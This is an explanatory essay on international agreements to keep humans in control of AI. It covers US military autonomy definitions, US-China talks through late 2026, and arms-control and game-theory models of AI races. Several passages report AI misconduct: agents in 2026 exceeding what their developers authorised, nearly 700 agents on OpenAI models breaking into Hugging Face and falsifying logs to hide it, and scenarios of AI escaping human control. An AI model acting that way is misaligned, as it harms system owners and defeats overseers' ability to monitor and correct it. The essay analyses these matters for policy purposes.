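# International agreements on human control over AI: the coordination problem and precedents from arms control

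## What would an agreement on human control commit its parties to?

An international agreement on human control over artificial intelligence (AI) would commit states to keeping people in charge of certain decisions that AI systems could otherwise take, or of the AI systems themselves. No treaty contains such a commitment today, though statements of intent are common. Simon Cleobury of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy wrote in a 2023 paper for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, that the major military powers had all rejected letting AI decide on the use of force. None had done so in a legally binding form.

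People use "human control" to mean quite different things. According to the American account in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that no "major military operation" should start without a human. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xi wants AI as a whole to remain "under human control".

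In the narrowest sense, human control means that a human decides on each use of force. In a wider sense, it means that humans can oversee, correct and stop an advanced AI system, whatever its purpose. In the widest sense, it means that humans keep authority over their institutions and over how AI develops. A state could accept the narrowest commitment and refuse the other two.

### A human decides on the use of force

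A party to this kind of agreement would promise that its forces will attack a target only if a person has decided to attack it. The promise would bind the commander who gives the order, the operator at the screen and the officials who designed and bought the weapon years earlier. Drafters would have to decide how far beyond the military the promise extends. The United States has had a policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012, but lawyers at the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic pointed out that it binds only the Department of Defense. It leaves out the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, as well as police and border guards.

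Military writers describe the human's role in relation to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon attacks only targets that a person has chosen. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon chooses and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can call off the attack. With the human *out* of the loop, nobody can intervene after the weapon is activated.

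The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy, defines near equivalents. A "semi-autonomous" weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An "autonomous" weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention. An "operator-supervised" weapon still counts as autonomous, even though a person can break off the attack. An operator may select a particular formation of enemy tanks and let the weapon choose among the vehicles in it, but "any tank of this model" is too broad to count as a human's selection. A fire-and-forget missile can qualify as semi-autonomous although nobody is steering it when it hits.

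None of this bans autonomous weapons. Most need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, and the design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase has been central to the American position in talks at the United Nations, according to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the phrase as ambiguous, with some reason, since a commander could find a very low level of judgment appropriate.

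The definitions may also change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. Bloomberg reported in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, published by NDTV, that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envisage systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. This would move humans from "in the loop" to "on the loop". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", but this statement does not specify which decisions are critical.

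Campaigners want a stronger standard, "meaningful human control". The International Committee of the Red Cross has also adopted the phrase, and in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) it urged states to preserve such control over the use of force. States have not agreed on what the phrase means. According to Tan in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), they cannot even agree on what an autonomous weapon is. One workable reading is that control is meaningful if the person exercising it could have found out that an attack was wrong and then stopped it.

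### Twenty seconds for each target

Suppose a machine has picked a hundred targets in a city, and an officer has twenty seconds to approve or reject each one, or just over half an hour for the whole list. Is the officer in control?

A system in which no weapon fires without a human's approval passes the loop test for human control. Its status under the American definitions is less clear. Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may propose and rank targets, provided that the operator keeps the decision to select, which the Department of Defense defines as identifying a target for engagement. Whether an operator who approves a target nominated by a machine has identified it is disputed.

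The law of war sets a harder test, which *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) summarises: an attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. An officer who sees coordinates and a confidence score can do none of this in twenty seconds. He can only decide whether to trust the machine. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of the hundred nominations are mistakes and that the officer, at this pace, catches one in five. Eight wrongful attacks would then go ahead with recorded human approval.

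So for this officer the answer is no. But twenty seconds can be enough. If the hundred targets are missiles closing on a ship, the officer only has to judge whether they are missiles, and may have time to spare. The American directive allows for such cases by exempting from senior review operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or a ship against sudden or massed attacks, provided they hit objects and not people. The answer also changes if analysts spent the previous week checking the list. The analysts then exercise most of the control, and the officer's glance is a last safeguard.

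Something like the first case may already exist. Journalists have reported that the Israeli army used two algorithmic tools, Lavender and The Gospel, to generate lists of people and objectives in Gaza. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) cautions that such tools help people find targets and should not be confused with autonomous weapons. A treaty that only banned autonomous weapons would therefore not cover the officer and his hundred targets. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told the US broadcaster VOA that unless states define which decisions must remain with humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

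### Humans can stop the system

The second meaning covers advanced AI in general, not just weapons. A party would promise that nobody on its territory builds or runs an advanced AI system that people cannot monitor, correct and shut down. The fear is loss of control, where humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. This fear became less abstract in 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) went beyond what their developers had authorised.

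Private firms would have to do most of the complying, because they build the most capable systems. To keep its promise, a government would have to pass a law, inspect companies and punish those that cheat, since giving orders to its own officers would not be enough. Governments already accept a version of this duty for systems that they use themselves. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June memorandum calls for national security agencies' AI systems to be "robust, steerable, controllable", and the Pentagon's ethical principles call for the ability to deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. Neither standard applies to a model that a company is still training in its own data centre.

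A commitment to keep AI systems stoppable is harder to word than a rule about strikes, because it concerns what would happen if people tried to stop a system, whereas a strike is an event with a time, a place and a person who ordered it. A successful shutdown test shows that the system stopped on that occasion, but it may not show what would happen when copies are running on other machines, or when so many customers depend on the system that nobody dares to switch it off. Drafters would also have to say which systems count as advanced, how quickly a stop must take effect and who may order one.

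The promise may also be impossible to keep past a certain level of capability. In a November 2026 essay quoted by VOA, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control over a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people in every field. If he is right, an honest party would have to promise not to build such a system at all, which is the third meaning of the agreement.

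### Humans keep their authority

An agreement on human control would bind the state itself. The state would commit to keeping lawmaking, courts, public money and military command in the hands of people who answer for their decisions, and to letting people decide what kinds of AI their societies develop and how fast. Wang calls the opposite outcome a "handover" of society to AI.

It is hard to say what would break this promise. A finance ministry might follow its AI system's advice on every budget line for five years. The minister would still sign each budget, but at some point she would have lost the ability to refuse, because her staff would no longer know how to draw one up without the system. No inspector could tell exactly when that happened. The officer's case raises the same problem, but here it is spread over a whole government and there is no single decision to examine.

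People who value human authority also disagree about what it requires. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Trump, quoted in the same VOA report, said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Each could claim to be defending people's right to govern themselves. A treaty could probably capture only narrow parts of the third meaning, such as a rule that a public authority must approve the training of any AI system above a given size.

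### Promises about decisions and promises about objects

Much past arms control dealt with physical objects. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, limited how many nuclear weapons each side could have. Two governments that distrust each other can still agree on how to count weapons. Verification, or checking that another party complies, is never easy, but when an agreement covers objects, the parties can at least look for them.

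A rule about who decides gives inspectors much less to observe than a limit on missiles does. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* points out that a "smart" weapon can look much like a "dumb" one of the same kind, since the difference lies in software. A state could also satisfy the inspectors and update the code after they leave. This shortens breakout, the time that a party needs to leave or violate an agreement and gain an advantage before the others can respond. A party might break out of a software limit in an afternoon, without the factories it would need to break out of a missile limit. A promise that humans will decide is weaker still, because a commander can break it by telling his officers to approve everything, without any change to the code.

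One way around this is to limit an object that stands in for the decision. Lamberth and Scharre note that several Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missiles, although the real concern was the nuclear warheads they carried, because outsiders could observe a missile more easily than its payload. Similarly, states worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, regardless of how intelligent they are. For advanced AI, the obvious stand-in is compute, the computing power that developers need to train a system. Such limits also catch harmless activity, because AI is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications. The chips that train a military model could also train a medical one.

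### Arms control, nonproliferation and the kinds of instrument

Lamberth and Scharre define arms control broadly, as any agreement between states that limits certain weapons at any stage, from early research to use in war. They count nonproliferation, which aims to keep a technology from reaching more states or groups, as one type of arms control. For AI, it helps to distinguish nonproliferation from arms control in the narrower sense, where rivals restrain themselves. Under nonproliferation, those who have a capability try to deny it to those who lack it, and may go on using it freely. A pact between Washington and Beijing to keep humans in command of their own forces would be arms control in the narrower sense, while a joint effort to keep the most capable models away from terrorists would be nonproliferation. Two rivals may well manage nonproliferation but fail to agree on limits for themselves.

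The instruments differ in how tightly they bind:

| Instrument | What a party does | Example | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral declaration or moratorium | Announces its own restraint | Moratoria on nuclear tests | The state can revoke it at any time |
| Political declaration | Endorses principles jointly with other states | US-led declaration on responsible military use of AI | No mechanism holds anyone to account |
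| Confidence-building measure | Opens a hotline, gives notice of tests or agrees on conduct | Proposed rules for encounters between uncrewed ships | Capabilities stay as they were |
| Supplier regime | Coordinates export limits with other sellers | Missile Technology Control Regime | Fails once buyers can find or build a substitute |
| Security Council resolution | Gives an assurance that the Council endorses | Assurances to states without nuclear weapons | States can ignore it |
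| Binding treaty | Accepts legal duties, sometimes with inspections | Chemical Weapons Convention | Slow to negotiate, and major powers may stay out |

In his RSIS paper, Cleobury proposed starting near the top of this table and working down. The five permanent members of the Security Council would first each declare that they will never use AI in the command, control and communications of their nuclear weapons. A resolution would then endorse those declarations and call on all states to keep humans responsible for decisions on the use of force.

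Lamberth and Scharre found that whether an agreement is legally binding has made little difference to whether arms control succeeds. States broke binding rules on poison gas in the First World War, while the informal missile-export regime has had some success. They think states comply mainly because they fear that a rival will answer a violation in kind. They do credit formal agreements with making expectations clear, which may be the best reason to write one on "human control", since the term is hard to pin down. The states in the UN talks on autonomous weapons have given themselves two years to develop an instrument and will settle its legal nature later, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

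### Who wants an agreement, and who doubts the need

Supporters of the narrow military promise want to protect civilians and ensure that someone is accountable for violations. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organisations warned of indiscriminate attacks and of violations for which no one is held accountable. The UN human rights office was also concerned that autonomous weapons which target people could spread to armed groups and criminals. Supporters of the wider promises are concerned about a larger risk, that people could lose all control of AI permanently.

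Some doubters argue that a new treaty might add little because the law of war already applies to these weapons. This is partly right, but existing law mostly concerns what an attack may do, and the example of the officer with twenty seconds shows how much depends on who decides and with what information. Others expect more automation to make war more careful. In the NDTV report, targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could check a proposed target against public maps and flag anomalies for a human to review. Cleobury also describes a "too soon" camp, which does not want rules while the science is still developing, and a "too late" camp, which thinks AI has already spread too far to regulate.

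The military objection to such an agreement is that human control slows forces down. In its revised doctrine, the Pentagon acknowledges that the pace of future war, together with adversaries' advances in AI, may force American troops to adopt "completely autonomous systems". If these systems really are faster and better, a military that promises to wait for a human decision can expect to lose to one that doesn't. But this reasoning partly depends on what the other side will do. A general who automates only because he expects his rival to do so would have less need to if both could credibly agree to hold back.

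## What have the United States and China agreed so far?

An agreement on human control would mean little without the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. By early December 2026 they had endorsed one broad declaration with many other countries, affirmed one sentence about nuclear weapons, opened a dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. The American government says they also agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions. None of this is legally binding, and neither government has published a text of the Shenzhen understanding.

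### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

The British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States and China were among the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration there, along with the European Union. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm if people misuse them or developers fail to keep them under control. They resolved to cooperate on understanding these risks but did not promise to refrain from anything, which may help to explain why so many governments signed.

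Later that month, President Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Woodside, California, and the two leaders authorised talks between their governments on the dangers of AI. The delegations met in Geneva in 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes and were soon disappointed. The Americans wanted to discuss the risk of humans losing control of AI, but the Chinese delegates dismissed the subject as academic and turned the conversation to American export controls, which Beijing regards as an attempt to hold China back.

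The two sides had also come for different reasons. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American side and treated the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk. China seemed to value them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had valued earlier talks on climate. A government with that aim can count a polite meeting as a success even if it produces no agreement. The two governments later agreed to hold a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*.

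Biden and Xi got further in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would be a much bigger promise. For example, an AI system could read the early-warning data, conclude that missiles are on their way and recommend a response that a president has ten minutes to accept or reject. This arrangement would satisfy the Lima statement because the president still makes the decision, but it would clearly break a rule that kept AI out of command and control.

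Neither leader gave up anything by making the pledge, since neither wanted to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thought it was valuable because it showed that the two countries could agree on anything about AI, and called it "a breaking of the seal". He urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but said they did not seem particularly interested.

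### The return to talks in 2026

The Trump administration changed its mind in the spring of 2026, after the American company Anthropic unveiled a model called Mythos. People across industry and government saw the model, which could break into computer systems, as an unprecedented cyberweapon. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals had led to quiet discussions, before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, about reviving the idea of an emergency channel. But Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, said that almost no US policymakers wanted formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw AI as a winner-takes-all race.

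At the Beijing summit, the leaders agreed to build what the White House called "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". A few days later, on 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two countries had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Ma, Wang and Chen, *Why AI cooperation between China and the US matters*, 2026).

Both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). This is a nonproliferation concern, and two rivals can cooperate on nonproliferation more comfortably than they can accept limits on themselves.

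In The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he did not think the two countries would be having discussions if China were ahead in AI. He said the United States would put its own best practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". Chinese officials could reasonably have concluded that the United States was inviting China to adopt American rules.

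### The dialogue and the incident channel

Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, took charge of the new dialogue, which placed AI alongside trade. The two countries' teams discussed AI during economic and trade consultations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

Before the summit, Trump seemed reluctant to accept limits on AI. He posted that super intelligence (SI), his administration's name for AI, would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China took the same position. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports both this and Xi's remark at the White House that AI development must always be "under human control". Xi also proposed that the two sides continue their dialogue and jointly prevent misuse,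 and said they should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

On 25 September the White House published a fact sheet on the results. According to its main passage, quoted in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. They had also agreed to set up a bilateral channel for SI incidents.

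The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson was less committal, saying that China "respects their choice of the term", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), and Chinese officials continued to say "AI". Although the name hardly matters, the episode is a reason for caution when only one of the two governments announces an agreement.

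An incident channel is a confidence-building measure, like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. It is meant to stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network during a test that went wrong, both governments would want Beijing to learn quickly, and believe, that nobody in Washington had ordered it.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that several things have to happen before such a call is possible. Each government first has to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, so that it knows about them. The two governments then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and find technical staff to run the channel.

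It is hard to settle which incidents one country should have to report to the other. Triolo suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In the summer of 2026, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models, and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Triolo's trigger would have required the United States to tell China about the break-in, but a rule that required serious harm might well not have.

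Secrecy is another obstacle, because a useful warning would reveal something about what a country's most advanced systems can do and how they failed. Triolo thought the channel would last only if both sides could protect sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that September's modest results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. In his view, China is behind but close enough to believe that it can catch up.

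### Ten days in November

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November, Bessent said that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences over AI but would advance the new dialogue in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, says Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

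Six days later the Commerce Department issued an interim rule that tightened limits on China's access to computing power. It increased scrutiny of processor exports to several countries and restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips rented remotely in data centres abroad. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The Treasury therefore helped draft the new restrictions while its head was leading the AI dialogue with China.

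China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the matter. Even so, Xi hugged Trump at Shenzhen airport on 18 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes the warmth as an attempt to keep the chip dispute from getting worse.

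The two leaders met on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They then joined Vladimir Putin for a three-way meeting and issued a joint declaration.

### Different accounts of Shenzhen

Bessent described the understanding in three different ways on CNBC the next day. He said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

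These promises differ in scope. Suppose an admiral orders a blockade and sends out two hundred armed drones, each of which chooses its own targets for a week. He has kept the promise about launching, because a human launched the operation. Whether he has kept the promise about autonomy depends on whether one drone's attack on one ship is a "major" action. He has broken the promise about any military decision, unless "involved" covers an order given a week earlier. It might, because "involved" is a weak word that also describes the officer who spends twenty seconds on each target.

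The Chinese account is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which the Chinese government published on its website on the day of the meeting. It reports that Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions, and it presents the remark as a call by Xi, not as something he and Trump settled. According to Xinhua, the only thing the two sides "agreed" to do was map out an action plan for their relationship.

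Xi's formula covers all AI, not just military AI like Bessent's, but it is even less specific about what anyone should do, and no commander or company could tell from it what to change.

Trump gave a third version at a press conference on 20 November. He said that he and Xi had agreed to put some "joint guardrails" in place, as Frudd reported in the Epoch Times article *Bessent* (2026). He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if these would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Yet in Shenzhen he had warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Perhaps he objects to rules written by an international body but not to rules that he and Xi might work out themselves, although he did not name any such rule.

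Bessent may be right about what the leaders said. Governments leave things out of their summaries, and Beijing may not have wanted to publicize a limit on its own armed forces. But it seems more likely that the leaders expressed similar views and Bessent reported them as an agreement, much as the White House had done with the term "super intelligence" in September. In that case, American and Chinese officials could leave Shenzhen with different ideas of what their leaders had promised.

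The declaration with Putin does not mention AI. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points, on reform of the United Nations, petroleum supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons. On nuclear weapons, the three leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be ..." and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

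This was a missed opportunity. Three of the five permanent members of the Security Council were present, and the sentence that Biden and Xi had affirmed in Lima would have fitted easily under the fourth point. Including it would have brought Russia into the pledge and been a step towards the joint assurance that Cleobury proposed. The leaders could still put the subject on the agenda of their nuclear dialogue.

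### What is missing

VOA noted that the Shenzhen understanding does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Without an agreed text, each government can describe its promise as it likes and change the description later. Military officers and programme managers in either country who wanted to comply would have no wording to consult.

Nobody has defined "major" either. The number of weapons fired is a poor measure. A ship's automated defences might fire hundreds of times in an hour without changing the course of a conflict, while a single missile fired at the wrong vessel in the Taiwan Strait could start a war. A definition based on the risk of escalation would make more sense, but a commander may not know that risk until after the attack.

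Neither side has offered any monitoring or said what would happen if it suspected the other of cheating. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

Meanwhile, both militaries are moving towards more automation. Frudd reported that Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced plans in a speech on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would expand the use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. This does not strictly contradict Bessent's words, because a military can automate a great deal and still have a human launch each operation. Domestic law could strengthen the promise. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve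 human accountability and judgment in the American military, but Congress had not passed either by the time of the summit.

The status of the dialogue is uncertain. In its September fact sheet, the White House promised another exchange by November, and experts expected it around the APEC summit. Neither government appears to have announced a separate round. The White House may have meant the leaders' own conversation, which is how IANS read the fact sheet at the time. On 10 November, Bessent still described the incident channel as something the two countries were setting up.

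### Why each side is wary

Trump said at his press conference after the summit, "Whoever wins SI wins." A government that believes this can accept only limits that will not slow it down. Bessent made a similar distinction when CNBC asked how the United States could work with China to restrain military AI and also beat it, calling the race and the military understanding "two very different" things. He said the United States had to stay ahead and that its best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier.

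The two probably can't stay so separate. A country that wins an AI race might gain, among other things, a faster military, and human involvement would slow that military somewhat. If the rule ever became a disadvantage, Trump's reasoning would be an argument for dropping it.

The main obstacle on the Chinese side is suspicion. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". He is an American describing Chinese thinking, and he had reason to look for an explanation of why his talks had stalled. Still, Washington has done a good deal to make the suspicion reasonable. It is trying to keep China from getting advanced chips, so China will probably wonder whether an American request to limit what it does with them is part of the same policy.

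Chinese negotiators can also respond to American warnings about losing control of AI by pointing to what each country's companies are building. Chinese companies have concentrated on using AI in manufacturing, robotics and other industries, while the big American firms are openly racing to build AI that can match people at any intellectual task. Beijing can ask why it should agree to restraints if only American firms are creating the risk.

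Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, believes China is behind in the AI race because it lacks chips, not because it is indifferent or chose another path. He pointed out that leaders of China's top laboratories had complained of a shortage of computing power, and that some had said they might never catch up. If he is right, a Chinese offer of restraint would be worth less than it seems, since China would be promising not to do something it could not yet do.

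Distrust has also spread to ordinary products. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, said American officials had restricted Chinese robots and considered extra security reviews of Chinese AI models. A Chinese government database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese company Alibaba then banned its staff from using it. The centre feared that such disputes could undermine the dialogue both governments had agreed to restart.

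Some Chinese experts want the dialogue to succeed but worry about where it might lead. One of them, quoted by the newsletter AI Safety in China, supported mechanisms for incident reporting and early warning but cautioned that security should not become an "all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. She also objected to a closed club of a few technological powers.

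In a May 2026 essay, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), one of China's oldest foreign-policy think tanks, listed AI among the areas where the two countries need to build strategic stability. CICIR has also argued for shared risk levels instead of fixed red lines. A red line forbids something outright, such as letting an AI system launch a nuclear weapon. With shared levels, the two governments would grade AI systems or incidents on a common scale and agree on what each grade requires, perhaps a phone call for one and a halt to testing for another.

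The two governments can adjust a scale as the technology changes, whereas a red line drawn in 2026 may be in the wrong place by 2028. A scale also lets them cooperate on lesser dangers before they agree on the gravest ones. But each government would grade its own systems and have a motive to grade them leniently, and a scale makes it easier to argue that nobody has broken the agreement. A red line seems better for the few decisions that both sides already say they would never give to a machine.

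## Why do rivals fail to agree on restraint that would benefit both?

The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, recognising that losing control of AI could be catastrophic. Each would be safer if neither took that risk, yet they have not agreed on any limit. Rivals often fail to reach agreements that would benefit both, even when neither is foolish or malicious. Political scientists have studied this problem for decades using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Much of their work concerns cheating and the fear of it, but disputes over the terms of a deal can be just as hard to resolve.

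### A race with invented numbers

In a simple example with invented numbers, two states could each develop a very powerful AI system, and the prize is worth 10. If both race, or if both restrain themselves and develop AI slowly, they share the prize equally. A state that races alone takes all of it. If at least one state races, there is a probability r that humans lose control of the AI, which would destroy the prize and leave each state with a loss of 100.

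A state that races alone can expect 10 × (1 − r) − 100r, or 10 − 110r. If both race, each can expect 5 − 105r. A state that restrains itself while its rival races gets no prize but still faces the danger, so it can expect −100r. If both restrain themselves, each gets 5.

| A state | Its rival | Payoff to the state at r = 1% | Payoff to the state at r = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Restrains itself | 8.9 | 4.5 |
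| Restrains itself | Restrains itself | 5 | 5 |
| Races | Races | 3.95 | −0.25 |
| Restrains itself | Races | −1 | −5 |

At r = 1%, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 8.9 instead of 5 if the rival holds back, and 3.95 instead of −1 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 3.95 each, when restraint would have given them 5 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both end up worse off even though neither government has made a mistake.

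At r = 5%, racing alone is worth only 4.5, so a state that is sure its rival will hold back prefers to hold back too. But if the rival races, the state still does better by racing than by holding back. This is an assurance problem, also called a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) explained it with Rousseau's hunters, who will all eat well if they trap a stag together but will lose it if one of them runs off after a rabbit.

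With these numbers, restraint is the better choice only if a state thinks its rival is at least about 90% likely to restrain itself too. A government that puts the probability at 80% will race, even though it would prefer that nobody did.

The game changes at r = 5/110, or about 4.5%, where racing alone and joint restraint are worth the same. Above that, the trust needed falls quickly, to about 43% at r = 10% and 19% at r = 20%, so greater danger makes cooperation easier, provided that both states see it.

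This result depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. If each project carried a separate 5% chance of disaster, joining a race would be worth about −5.2, slightly worse than the −5 from staying out, and a state would do best to restrain itself whatever its rival did. A government that races because "someone else will build it anyway" is betting that its own project adds little to the risk.

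### Different estimates, different games

States that judge the risk differently face different incentives. Suppose one government thinks r is 1% and the other thinks it is 5%. The relaxed government will race whatever the other does. The worried one would rather hold back, but it knows its rival will race, so it races too and, by its own estimate, gets −0.25 instead of 5. Better inspections would not help, because the worried government already knows what its rival is doing. Even two worried governments can race if one of them wrongly believes the other is relaxed.

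If the Chinese delegates at the Geneva talks sincerely regarded loss of control as an academic subject, American negotiators would have had to change that view before any promise of restraint was worth much.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that competition over superintelligence is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that the assumption some people use to justify a US race, that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, also implies that racing is dangerous. An AI system that could defeat a nuclear-armed great power could also destroy its maker if it escaped control. Gaining a decisive advantage would also require capabilities to grow extremely fast, which is when loss of control is most likely. Rivals would have reason to attack before the system was finished, and the few people who ran it would have the means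 to overthrow their own government. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

The link between prize and danger seems right, but Katzke and Futerman go too far in saying that a "non-negligible" probability of these disasters is enough to make both states prefer restraint. In the invented example, a 1% chance of a loss ten times the size of the prize still leaves a prisoner's dilemma. Their illustrative payoffs favor cooperation much more: 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for racing together and 0 for restraint alone. (Their table describes a trust dilemma only if one reads the column player's payoff first.) With those payoffs, a state needs only 11% confidence that its rival will show restraint, but nobody knows whether the true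 figure is closer to 11% or 90%.

They also show how a rational government might knowingly accept a risk of human extinction. Suppose American leaders believe that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control. They also believe that if they hold back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, and they consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. They will go ahead, because the risk from building it is smaller than the risk from holding back.

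If trust were the only obstacle, two governments could probably overcome it by talking. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, found it far-fetched that a few states would fail to coordinate in a stag hunt if coordination were their only difficulty. He was writing about pre-emptive war, but the point applies here too. American and Chinese officials have discussed AI on and off since 2024, so something other than trust is probably preventing agreement. One government may consider the danger small, or the two may want different terms.

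### Defence that looks like a threat

Jervis thought rivals fail to cooperate mainly because each fears being exploited if it holds back and the other does not. This fear contributes to the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open. British ministers thought this did not threaten Germany, since no victory at sea would bring them closer to Berlin. But the same navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade.

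The same ambiguity applies to AI. Bessent presents American leadership at the frontier as a defence, but Chinese officials cannot easily tell whether a laboratory leads for defence or dominance.

Leaders who don't understand the dilemma make it worse. They assume everyone can see their weapons are defensive, so they take any objection as a sign of guilt. Jervis quotes Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, who told senators in 1949 that any country that felt threatened by the NATO treaty should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth."

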